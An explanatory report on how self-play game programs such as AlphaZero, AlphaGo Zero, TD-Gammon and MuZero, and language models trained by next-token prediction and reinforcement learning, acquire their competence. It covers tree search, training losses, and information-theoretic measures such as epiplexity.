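# Where the competence of self-play and next-token-trained AI systems comes from

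## How are these systems trained, and what goes into them?

Self-play and next-token prediction are two methods of training neural networks, the programs behind most present-day artificial intelligence. In self-play, a program learns to play a game well by playing against copies of itself. The best-known program trained this way is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. In next-token prediction, a language model learns to work with text by repeatedly predicting how existing texts continue. Companies use this method to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and now follow it with reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error.

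Older chess programs got much of their skill directly from people. Stockfish, the 2016 computer-chess champion, judged positions by hand-made features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety, and chose its opening moves from a carefully tuned book (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Nobody wrote anything comparable for AlphaZero or for a language model, so the source of their skill is much less clear.

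### Networks, weights and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which hold whatever the network has learned. It takes in numbers that encode, say, a chess position or a stretch of text, multiplies and adds them in many successive layers, and outputs other numbers. Designers choose the layout of the layers, called the *architecture*, but not the weights, which start out random.

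*Gradient descent* changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces a measured error. Suppose a toy network has a single weight, w, that multiplies its input. If the input is 3 and w is 2, the output is 6, but the right output is 9. Measured as the square of the difference, the error is 9, and calculus shows that at this point it falls at a rate of 18 per unit increase in w. Raising w by one hundredth of that rate, or 0.18, brings w to 2.18, the output to 6.54 and the error to about 6.05. After enough such steps, w settles at 3.

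A working network has millions or billions of weights, and the computer finds the slope for all of them at once, but the step is the same and includes nothing specific to chess or grammar. Whether training produces a chess player or a translator depends largely on what the error measures and on the examples used in training.

### Policies, rewards and verifiers

A *policy* is the set of probabilities that a system gives to its possible actions in a situation. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual notation, in which s is the situation or state, a is an action, r is a reward and π is the policy, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. AlphaZero's chess policy covers 4,672 coded moves and gives the illegal ones a probability of zero. A language model's actions are *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and its policy gives a probability to every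 token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has 250,624 entries in the larger models of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. A language model writes by drawing one token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text.

A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome, such as +1 for a won game or a correct answer. The *verifier* is whatever determines whether the attempt succeeded, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker, a suite of software tests or an answer key. A reward gives much less guidance than a worked example. The loser of a forty-move game, for instance, gets −1, a score that doesn't show which move was the mistake.

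### Three kinds of training

**Self-play.** AlphaZero started with random weights and played both sides of every game. Before each move it ran a *tree search*, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the network's estimates guided the search towards promising lines of play. When the game ended, the rules determined the score: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights to bring the network's predicted result closer to the actual one, and its move probabilities closer to those produced by the search. The adjusted network played the next games.

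Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 5 per cent in some position and forecasts a draw, scored as 0. The search finds good continuations after the knight move and uses 400 of its 800 simulated lines of play on it. The player goes on to win. The training step then moves the probability slightly from 5 per cent towards 50, and the forecast slightly towards +1, the score for a win. This is the adjustment for one position in one game. Silver and colleagues ran 44 million games of chess in about nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate them. They had generalised the method from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that played only Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, a later account by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in the journal *Science*, reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero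 won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

**Next-token prediction** trains a model on existing text. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the text reads "A bishop moves along the diagonals", and after "A bishop moves along the" the model gives 30 per cent to "board" and 10 per cent to "diagonals". The training step raises the probability of "diagonals" and lowers that of the alternatives. This requires no verifier, because the text supplies the answer at every position, but it also means that nothing checks whether the text is true. A page that said bishops move along the ranks would shift the weights just as strongly in the wrong direction, and only the greater number of correct pages would counteract it.

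The product of this stage is a *base model*, a language model before any reinforcement. A base model continues text, which is a broader ability than answering questions. Given a question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. The biggest *K2-Horizon* model has about 380 billion weights. Its developers trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens in the main prediction phase and about 1.9 trillion more, from carefully selected material, in a follow-up phase.

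**Prediction followed by reinforcement.** Reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, come from a base model that developers have trained further with rewards. Suppose the task is 17 × 24. The model produces eight attempts, each with its own working, and three of them end in 408. An answer key gives those three a reward of 1 and the others 0, and gradient descent then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less so. Nobody has shown the model how to multiply at this stage. The key holds nothing except "408", so every method that the training strengthens is one that the model itself produced. (If one of the three blundered twice and the errors cancelled, its blunders gain probability as well.)

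Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. An older, related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gets its scores from a second network, a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic verifier, as *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, explains. Developers can use both methods on a single model, and they usually add *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate hand-picked demonstrations of the wanted behaviour through next-token prediction.

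The leading developers of 2026 combine next-token prediction with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model to work on pre-training (the prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment. Its safety documentation describes changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public web text, public and private datasets, and the output of other models as training material. It also describes extensive post-training after the prediction stage and reviews the model's conduct in reinforcement-learning environments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from late 2025, mentions reinforcement learning that uses problem-solving and theorem-proving data. The K2 Team gives the most detail. After the prediction stages, it used reinforcement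 learning to train five separate copies of its largest model, one each for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when unsure. In each domain, the model acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the result. The team then merged the weights of the five copies into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

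### Four possible sources

Whatever ends up in the weights has to come from somewhere, and there are four places to look:

- **Designers' choices**: the architecture, the learning rule, and the objective, meaning what counts as an error or earns a reward.
- **Human records**: books, web pages, program code, recorded games, worked solutions, people's ratings of answers.
- **The task's rules or environment**: the rules of chess, a proof checker, a computer that runs a program and returns the output.
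- **Computation spent in training**: the games played, the lines searched, the attempts sampled, the gradient steps taken.

DeepMind trained AlphaZero without human games, an opening book or tables of solved endgames. It supplied the full rules, which the search uses to work out where each move leads, and a great deal of computation. Silver and colleagues list five pieces of game-specific knowledge given to the system: the rules, an input and output format shaped like the board, a coding of pieces and moves that follows the rules, a level of random exploration matched to the typical number of legal moves, and a cap on the length of games. The list doesn't include the designers' more general choices, such as using tree search, which also suit board games well.

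A base model has nearly the reverse mix of inputs. It gets a vast amount of human records, along with the designers' choices and computation, but not the rules of most tasks. It is trained on text about chess without playing the game, so any regularities of chess it learns must come from what people wrote. However, some recent training text was written by models. The K2 Team had models generate roughly 10 trillion tokens of its pre-training data by rewriting documents, solving problems and so on, and the data for Claude Fable 5.1 also include other models' output. Such text is partly an indirect human record, because the models that wrote it learned from human text, and partly the stored result of computation. I doubt anyone can say in what proportion.

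Systems trained by prediction and then reinforcement clearly contain all four ingredients, so today's leading models are the hardest case in which to separate their contributions. Even the verifier can be a mixture, since an answer key is a human record used as a rule. According to *K2-Horizon*, pre-training gives the model most of its knowledge, and later training sharpens it on selected domains, which is a common view among developers. The report is describing the pipeline here, not measuring what each ingredient contributes, and an ingredient that is clearly present may contribute very little to the result.

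### Competence, and a puzzle about chess

In this report, *competence* means reliable success at a kind of task, whatever produces it and whether or not the system understands the task. A pocket calculator is competent at long division in this sense, and AlphaZero's results alone show that it is competent at chess. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether some of these systems also understand what they do, but one can establish that a system succeeds, and investigate why, before settling that dispute.

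Chess makes the question sharp because so little goes in. Written compactly as code, the rules fit in a few hundred bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. AlphaZero's network has somewhat more than 20 million weights, most of them in about forty layers of some 590,000 each, and the trained program beats every human. (The evidence for that last point is indirect but strong. Chess programs passed the human world champion in 1997 and kept improving for two decades, and AlphaZero then beat one of the best of them.)

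The network cannot play well just by storing the right move for each position it met in training, because it met too few of them. Training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47. A new opponent will therefore soon steer the network into positions it never saw, and what it learned has to be general enough to work there.

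The number of weights in AlphaZero's network does not measure how much it knows about chess. The network already had all 20 million before its first game, when their values were random and its play was worthless. Nine hours later AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, though no one had changed the rules or added any human games. Training had added only computation and random numbers, which set the initial weights and varied the moves. People ordinarily think of computation as working out what its inputs already determine. On that view, everything AlphaZero learned about chess was in the few hundred bytes of rules from the start, yet a person can read the rules in ten minutes and still play badly.

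## Where does a self-play system's knowledge come from?

The best-documented case is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which DeepMind developed AlphaZero, because DeepMind had already built Go programs that learned from people. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170 and the number of possible moves at roughly 250 a turn. The original AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in human expert games and from self-play, and in March 2016 a version of it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games.

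In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that it "becomes its own teacher". The program can do this because it has two parts, a network and a tree search. The network guides the search, but the search picks better moves than the network does alone, so the network can learn from it.

### The training loop

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network with two outputs. The first, **p**, is a list of probabilities for the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass). The second, v, is a forecast of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Both outputs are useless when the network's weights are random.

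Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The simulations build a tree of possible moves and replies. For each move in the tree, the program stores the network's probability for it, P (the *prior*), the number of simulations that have gone through it, N, and the average forecast of the positions they reached, Q. One simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + U at each turn. Here U = C × P × √(total visits to all moves in that position) / (1 + N), and C is a constant.
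2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it to get **p** and v. If the game is over, take the score from the rules.
3. Carry the result back along the path. Each move on it gains one visit, and its Q becomes the new average, counted from the side of the player who chose the move.

U is proportional to P/(1 + N), so it is large for moves to which the network assigns a high probability and shrinks as a move is visited more often. The search therefore starts with high-probability moves and later concentrates on moves that have led to good positions.

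The program then converts the visit counts into search probabilities, **π**. For the first thirty moves of a game, these are simply each move's share of the visits, and the program draws its move from them. After that, it plays the most visited move. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, and every position gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the loss

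l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

As in AlphaZero, the first term measures the error in the forecast, and the second measures the mismatch between the network's probabilities and the search's. The third penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit quirks of particular games. The cycle then repeats with the new weights.

### One position in numbers

Suppose Black is to move early in a game. The network gives move A a probability of 0.70 and move B 0.05, with the remaining 0.25 spread evenly over 250 other moves. It rates the positions after A at +0.40 for Black. Let C be 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

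The first simulations all go to A. The twenty-first reaches an unlikely-looking reply by White that captures several black stones. The search chooses White's moves by the same formula, from White's side, so later simulations through A also go to this reply, and each returns about −0.50. After ten of these, A's average has fallen from +0.40 to +0.10. Meanwhile, B's U has been growing because total visits have risen while B has had none.

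| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Q + U after 16 simulations | 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56 | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Q + U after 30 simulations | 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 | 0 + 0.27 = 0.27 |
| Visits after 1,600 simulations | 57 | 1,543 |
| Share of visits | 3.6% | 96.4% |

The thirty-first simulation is the first to visit B. If the positions after B turn out to be worth +0.30, the formula sends nearly all the remaining simulations there. The network's training target for this position is then 96.4 per cent for B and 3.6 per cent for A. With the old probabilities, the second term of the loss is about 2.90, and it would fall to 0.72 if the network gave B 0.50 and A 0.25. A single training step achieves only a small part of that reduction, but it changes weights that the network also uses for other positions. After enough such examples, the network may give lower probabilities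 to moves like A in positions the system has never searched.

The rules of capture determined the position after White's reply. The network had evaluated A incorrectly, but it evaluated this later position correctly, so the program could detect that A was a mistake without a person telling it.

### Why the search is better than its guide

A *policy improvement operator* is a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. In the example, the search took in 0.70 for A and 0.05 for B and returned 0.036 and 0.964. Silver and colleagues apply the term to tree search because the search probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the network's own.

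Part of the gain comes from looking later in the game, where threats have turned into captures and are easier to recognise. Because the search follows the rules, it reaches only positions that could really arise, and where a line of play ends the game, the rules supply the true result in place of the forecast. Averaging also helps, because a network's scattered errors tend to cancel over many positions, as Silver and colleagues point out in their account of AlphaZero. Older chess programs instead pick the best value for each side in turn, so one badly overrated position can determine the move chosen.

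The first network is random, however, so the improvement operator has nothing useful to improve at first. Early on, reliable information comes from finished games. Even in nearly random play, the side that has captured more stones wins more often, so training v on the results would make its forecasts crudely favor positions with more captures. The search could then look for moves that lead to captures. That would fit the games Silver and colleagues examined. After three hours of training, the program captured stones greedily, like a human beginner, and after nineteen hours it showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive.

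This alternation is called *policy iteration*. One step estimates how good the current policy is, and the next uses the estimate to find a better one. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) describes it as an inner process, in which search improves the policy, nested in an outer one, in which the network learns from the result. Since the network can only approximate what the search found, a round of training may make it worse. As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero let a new version generate training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best version so far. AlphaZero dropped the safeguard, updated one network continually, and still became stronger than the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

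### Self-play against human games

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, after 36 hours, and beat it 100 games to 0 in a match after 72 hours.

This does not yet isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler search. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a second network, of identical architecture, on human games from the KGS Go server. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network picked the professional's move 54.3 per cent of the time, against 49.0 per cent for the self-play network. Yet within the first 24 hours of training, the self-play program was already beating the player built on the human-trained network. Predicting expert moves and playing well are evidently different skills, and the self-play network was better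 at one that matters more in a game. Its error in forecasting who would win the professionals' games was 0.177, against 0.207, on a scale where always forecasting an even result scores 0.25. (The running text of the article gives the human-trained network the advantage here as well, but the tables show the reverse.)

This result may not apply to learning from people in general. The KGS games were played by amateurs, and their supply was limited, whereas self-play can always produce more. Because of that limit, the team had to give the forecasting term a weight of only 0.01 to keep the network from memorising results.

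AlphaGo Master used the same architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it trained on human games before self-play and had hand-made input features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games, then beat Master by 89 games to 11. Superhuman Go therefore doesn't require human game records. Those records may have held Master back, but the hand-made features and other differences could also have contributed to its loss.

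During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some human knowledge of Go, including several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals use. At 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was also common in professional play, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero likewise arrived at all twelve of the most popular human chess openings. This is good evidence that much of human opening theory reflects the games themselves rather than just convention, because the programs shared only the rules with the people who developed that theory. But the programs kept a human sequence only until they found something that did better in their own games.

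The order of learning differed more. A *ladder* is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, often diagonally across the whole board. Beginners learn ladders early, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, often mishandled them, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). Plausibly, this is because a person can learn a ladder as a short rule (follow the zigzag and see what it runs into), while the program must either search dozens of moves deep or learn an equivalent rule in its weights from examples. Self-play apparently makes some simple ideas hard to learn, and a superhuman program can still have weaknesses.

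### What the designers supplied

DeepMind's phrase for training from random weights was *tabula rasa*, "blank slate". Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that these claims were overstated and argued that AI research should pay more attention to innate structure. AlphaGo Zero's slate was blank with respect to human games, but its designers had built in a good deal, much of which AlphaZero shared:

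- The rules, with a scoring system that a computer can apply to any final board, because the usual human ways of scoring are not well defined if play stops before the boundaries of territory are settled.
- The form of the input, a 19 by 19 image of the current board and recent ones, and the fact that a Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects it. The program used this fact to turn each training position into eight.
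- The network's architecture, which came from image recognition and suits patterns of neighbouring points on a grid.
- The search method, with settings that the team tuned for strong self-play.

The network's architecture had a large effect on playing strength. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same self-play games and compared them in *Elo*, a rating scale on which a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75 per cent of games. The newer style of layers added over 600 points, and combining the two outputs in a single network added about another 600. Because the designs trained on the same games, neither gain came from better training data. The team attributes the second gain partly to more efficient computation, which matters when every player has five seconds a move, but mainly to the need for one internal representation that serves both outputs.

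AlphaZero made no use of the Go board's symmetry and did without most game-specific tuning, but still won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. However, it had trained on 21 million games of Go, over four times as many, so more computation may have made up for not using symmetry. Designers can often save computation by supplying structure. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that the open program KataGo, with an improved training method, was about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaGo Zero.

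This built-in structure does not include knowledge of how to play a particular game, though. AlphaZero used the same architecture for Go, chess and shogi, yet *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained on one cannot play another well. The knowledge that separates a chess network from a Go network must have come from the rules and the games played under them.

### TD-Gammon and the help of the dice

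A quarter of a century before AlphaGo Zero, Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, by self-play. The simplest version started with random weights, and its only input was the number of checkers at each location. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that after 200,000 games, a network with just 40 hidden units (the internal nodes between input and output) played about as well as his earlier program, Neurogammon. Neurogammon, which had won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad, had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made features.

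TD-Gammon learned without a tree search. It scored the positions after each legal move, played the best one, and nudged each forecast of the result towards the forecast for the next position. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the next forecast. This spread information about winning backwards from the end of the game, one position at a time.

Backgammon suits this method unusually well, and Tesauro attributes much of that to the dice. They force the program into varied positions, whereas in a game without chance two copies might keep repeating a narrow set of moves and settle on a terrible strategy that works only against itself. The dice also help games finish. A game between random players can take thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people, but it does end, which gives the program a result to learn from. Finally, because of the dice, a small change in position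 usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, while in chess moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss.

The learning rule may have mattered less than the game. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair trained a competitive backgammon network by simple hill-climbing, starting with all weights at zero and using no gradient descent or reinforcement learning. Go was much harder. *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, from the same period, had to add randomness to the choice of moves, and its basic network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat a weak public program.

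AlphaGo Zero's designers built in substitutes for what the dice gave TD-Gammon. Random noise made up a quarter of the weight in the priors for the current position, so that the search might try any move, and the random draws in the first thirty moves varied the games further. A limit of 722 moves ensured that every game ended. Nothing smoothed out the value of a Go position, but the search played out the tactics, so the network's forecasts did not need to be as accurate.

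Human knowledge still helped TD-Gammon. After Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, TD-Gammon surpassed every earlier backgammon program and came close to the best human players. It then changed how people played. For thirty years, experts had made a risky move called *slotting* with certain opening rolls. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, tournament players tried it successfully, and slotting almost disappeared.

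### MuZero: when the program must learn the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules at every step, so its strength might come mostly from having a perfect simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) tests this with MuZero, a program that searches without the simulator. According to the paper, AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after a move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. In MuZero, a learned model replaces the rules for all three purposes.

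One part of MuZero's network converts the board into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state. A third computes move probabilities and a forecast of the game's result from a hidden state, as in AlphaZero. The search runs entirely on hidden states. Training only requires them to lead to accurate predictions of the search's choices and the game's result, over five moves at a time, so they don't have to depict a board.

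MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go without using a simulator for imagined moves, so a program can learn enough about the rules from experience to search well. Its learned model worked even in Go searches about a hundred times longer than those in its training. But MuZero still depended on real games, in which the environment listed the legal moves in the current position, carried out the chosen move and reported the winner. This feedback corrected its mistakes. The designers also gave it the last 100 chess positions so that it could predict draws correctly.

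The learned model had clearer limits outside board games. On 57 Atari video games, longer searches brought only small gains, which levelled off at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate there. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model can become increasingly inaccurate for policies unlike those that produced its training data, which limits how far planning can improve on the current policy. AlphaZero has an advantage here because it searches with the exact rules, which give the right next position even after a move that nobody has tried. A program must examine such moves to discover something new.

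### What the rules, the search and the network contribute

The rules are the only source of information in a self-play system that does not depend on the system's own estimates. They determine which positions can follow which, and who has won. MuZero shows that a program can learn how positions follow one another, but it still needed the rules to determine the winner. If Go were scored so that the player with less territory won, the same algorithm would learn to play for less territory.

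The search uses computation to find better moves, both in play and in training. In a tournament with five seconds a move, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 Elo. When it played without search, always choosing the network's most probable move, its rating was 3,055. The rating formula gives the weaker player about one chance in 200,000 of winning, though this is an extrapolation that no tournament could check. A system's competence at Go can therefore depend heavily on the computation it does when choosing a move, as well as on its weights.

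The search may matter even more during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training on the game *Ms. Pac-Man* with a standard method that learns without search, the program improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested MuZero's components more systematically and found that planning was most useful during learning, for computing training targets and generating data, rather than for choosing actions after training.

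The network guides the search and accumulates its results. With 250 possible moves a turn, 1,600 simulations could not cover every line even two moves deep, so the search needs a guide to which lines to explore. Before AlphaGo, Go programs judged positions in their tree searches by playing random games to the end, and with much hand-made Go expertise they reached strong amateur level. The trained network replaced both the random games and the expertise. Without search, it was rated 3,055 Elo, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors.

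Most of the network's knowledge of Go consists of the results of earlier searches and games, stored in a form general enough to use in new positions, even though the rules determined from the start which moves were good.

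## Can computation create knowledge that was not in the rules?

If the rules of a game determine which moves are good, self-play seems only to work out what the rules already imply. Two theorems that limit how much information a deterministic process can add support this view. Together they imply that AlphaZero's weights contain little more information than the rules of chess, the training program and a random seed.

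### Two theorems against new information

The *data processing inequality* belongs to Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures information by the uncertainty it removes:

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Here W is the subject of interest, X is the data about it, and Y is the result of any processing of X. The *mutual information* I(X;W) is the average number of bits by which X reduces uncertainty about W. The inequality therefore means that processing data cannot make it more informative about W. Software can make a blurred photograph of a number plate easier to read, but it cannot recover a digit that the blur has completely erased.

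The second theorem concerns *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of π, whose digits look random but come from a short program. A long series of coin flips usually has no such program, and fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No program can compute K for every string, but here an upper bound is enough:

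K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

One can print f(x) by running the shortest program for x and passing the result to the shortest program for f. The code that joins the two programs adds a constant length c. The output of a process is therefore never much more complex than its input and the process combined.

In AlphaZero's case, x is the rules plus a seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" draws. The training program is f, and the trained weights are f(x). At four bytes each, 20 million weights fill about 80 megabytes, whereas the rules, program and seed would surely fit in less than one. (Chance differences in timing between thousands of chips would add some random bits to a real run, but no information about chess.) Shannon's theory sets an even lower limit, because the best move in a chess position is a fixed fact with no uncertainty to remove, so learning it counts as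 zero bits.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that both theories miss almost all of what AlphaZero learned, such as openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces. They accept the theorems but object to the underlying assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited time to compute.

### Limiting the observer's time

Encryption shows why the assumption of unlimited computing matters. By Shannon's measure, an encrypted message can contain as much information for an enemy as the plain text, because an enemy with unlimited computing could decrypt it. In practice the enemy learns nothing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) therefore restricts the observer to a fixed family of prediction methods, and defines usable information as how much the data improve the best prediction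 within that family. By this definition, decrypting a message creates usable information.

This earlier measure captures how well an observer can predict, but not how much the observer must learn in order to do so. It also limits only the time spent on making a prediction, while Finzi and colleagues include the time spent on finding the method. They consider every program P that can assign a probability to the data X within T steps, and choose the one that minimises

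|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to write down the data using the program. An outcome that the program gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, because log₂ 8 = 3, so better predictions reduce the number of bits needed. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T, and the second term for that program is their *time-bounded entropy*, H_T. Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with time T can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer.

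Suppose a deterministic process has produced a million bits, and there are three candidate programs:

| Program | Its length | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each bit as a coin flip | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses many patterns to predict each bit with 90% accuracy | 5,000 | 469,000 | 474,000 |
| Repeats the original process exactly, which takes a thousand years | 300 | 0 | 300 |

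For an observer with one day, the second program is the best one available, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 469,000 bits. For an observer with a thousand years, they are 300 bits and 0. Pure noise and simple repeating patterns both have low epiplexity for every observer. No program does better than the coin-flip program on noise, and a very short program predicts a repeating pattern perfectly.

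Finzi and colleagues prove that a deterministic process can create randomness for an observer with limited computing power. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no reasonably fast program can tell from coin flips. The string has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though a short program produced it. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. Their theorem about structure is much weaker. Under the same assumption, there are data sources whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They call this a very modest amount, and the proof does not identify any such source. The evidence that computation creates a lot of structure therefore comes mainly from experiments.

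### Reading epiplexity off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks. Finzi and colleagues estimate how much a network learned during training. Counting its weights would overstate this, particularly if the network is large and has seen little data.

Imagine a sender who transmits the training data to a receiver. Both start with the same untrained network and update it in the same way after each item. Each item costs as many bits as the network's loss on it, log 1/P, so the items become cheaper as the network improves. At the end, the receiver has both the data and a trained network. Subtracting what the data would have cost with the trained network leaves an estimate of the cost of the network itself:

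|P| ≈ Σ (log 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

Zᵢ is the i-th item, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that item, and P_M is the final network. This sum is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss on a graph of loss against training data. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays flat, the area is a triangle of one million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

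The method is convenient because developers record loss curves anyway, but it isn't rigorous. Both quantities in the subtraction may exceed their true minimums, so the difference can be too high or too low. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

A second method avoids these problems by training a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" network and counting the bits needed to convey each sample to someone who already has the student. It takes two to ten times as long as the loss-curve method, whose estimates are typically several times larger. The two methods mostly rank datasets similarly, so comparisons between datasets are more trustworthy than any particular number of bits.

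### Three automata

Finzi and colleagues tested whether computation can create structure by applying the second method to *elementary cellular automata*. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a rule completely, and there are 256 rules.

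The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on three of the rules:

| Rule | A cell's next state | The networks' loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Made no progress | Maximal | Almost none |
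| 54 | Its own state, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Kept falling slowly with more computation | Medium | High |

An observer with unlimited time would find the final row equally easy to predict under all three rules, because the starting row and the rule determine it. Rule 15 is easy for any observer because it shifts the row by one cell and flips every cell at each step, so after 48 steps the flips have cancelled and the row has only moved. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a network that recognises them can predict part of the result.

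All three processes ran for the same number of steps from almost identical programs, but only rule 54 gave the networks much to learn. So computation creates learnable structure only when the process has regularities that an observer can use without repeating all the steps. In chess, an extra queen usually wins, and a player can use this fact without working out the winning moves. A game whose winner is decided by running rule 30 on the final board could have rules as short as those of chess, but a system would probably learn very little from it through self-play.

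A further experiment tested whether learned patterns take the place of computing time. Networks had to predict the state of rule 54 after 64 steps. Some predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out 16 rows on the way, four steps apart. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had found the short solution, which is to apply the rule over and over. They did not confirm this by looking inside the networks, but it would explain why more computation led to less learned structure. They also consider the case unusual, since the short solution usually requires more computation than is available.

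### Perfect chess is a short program

Chess has a short solution too. The *minimax* procedure scores every finished game by the rules and works backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw. A programmer could write this procedure in about a page of code, and the program would play perfectly.

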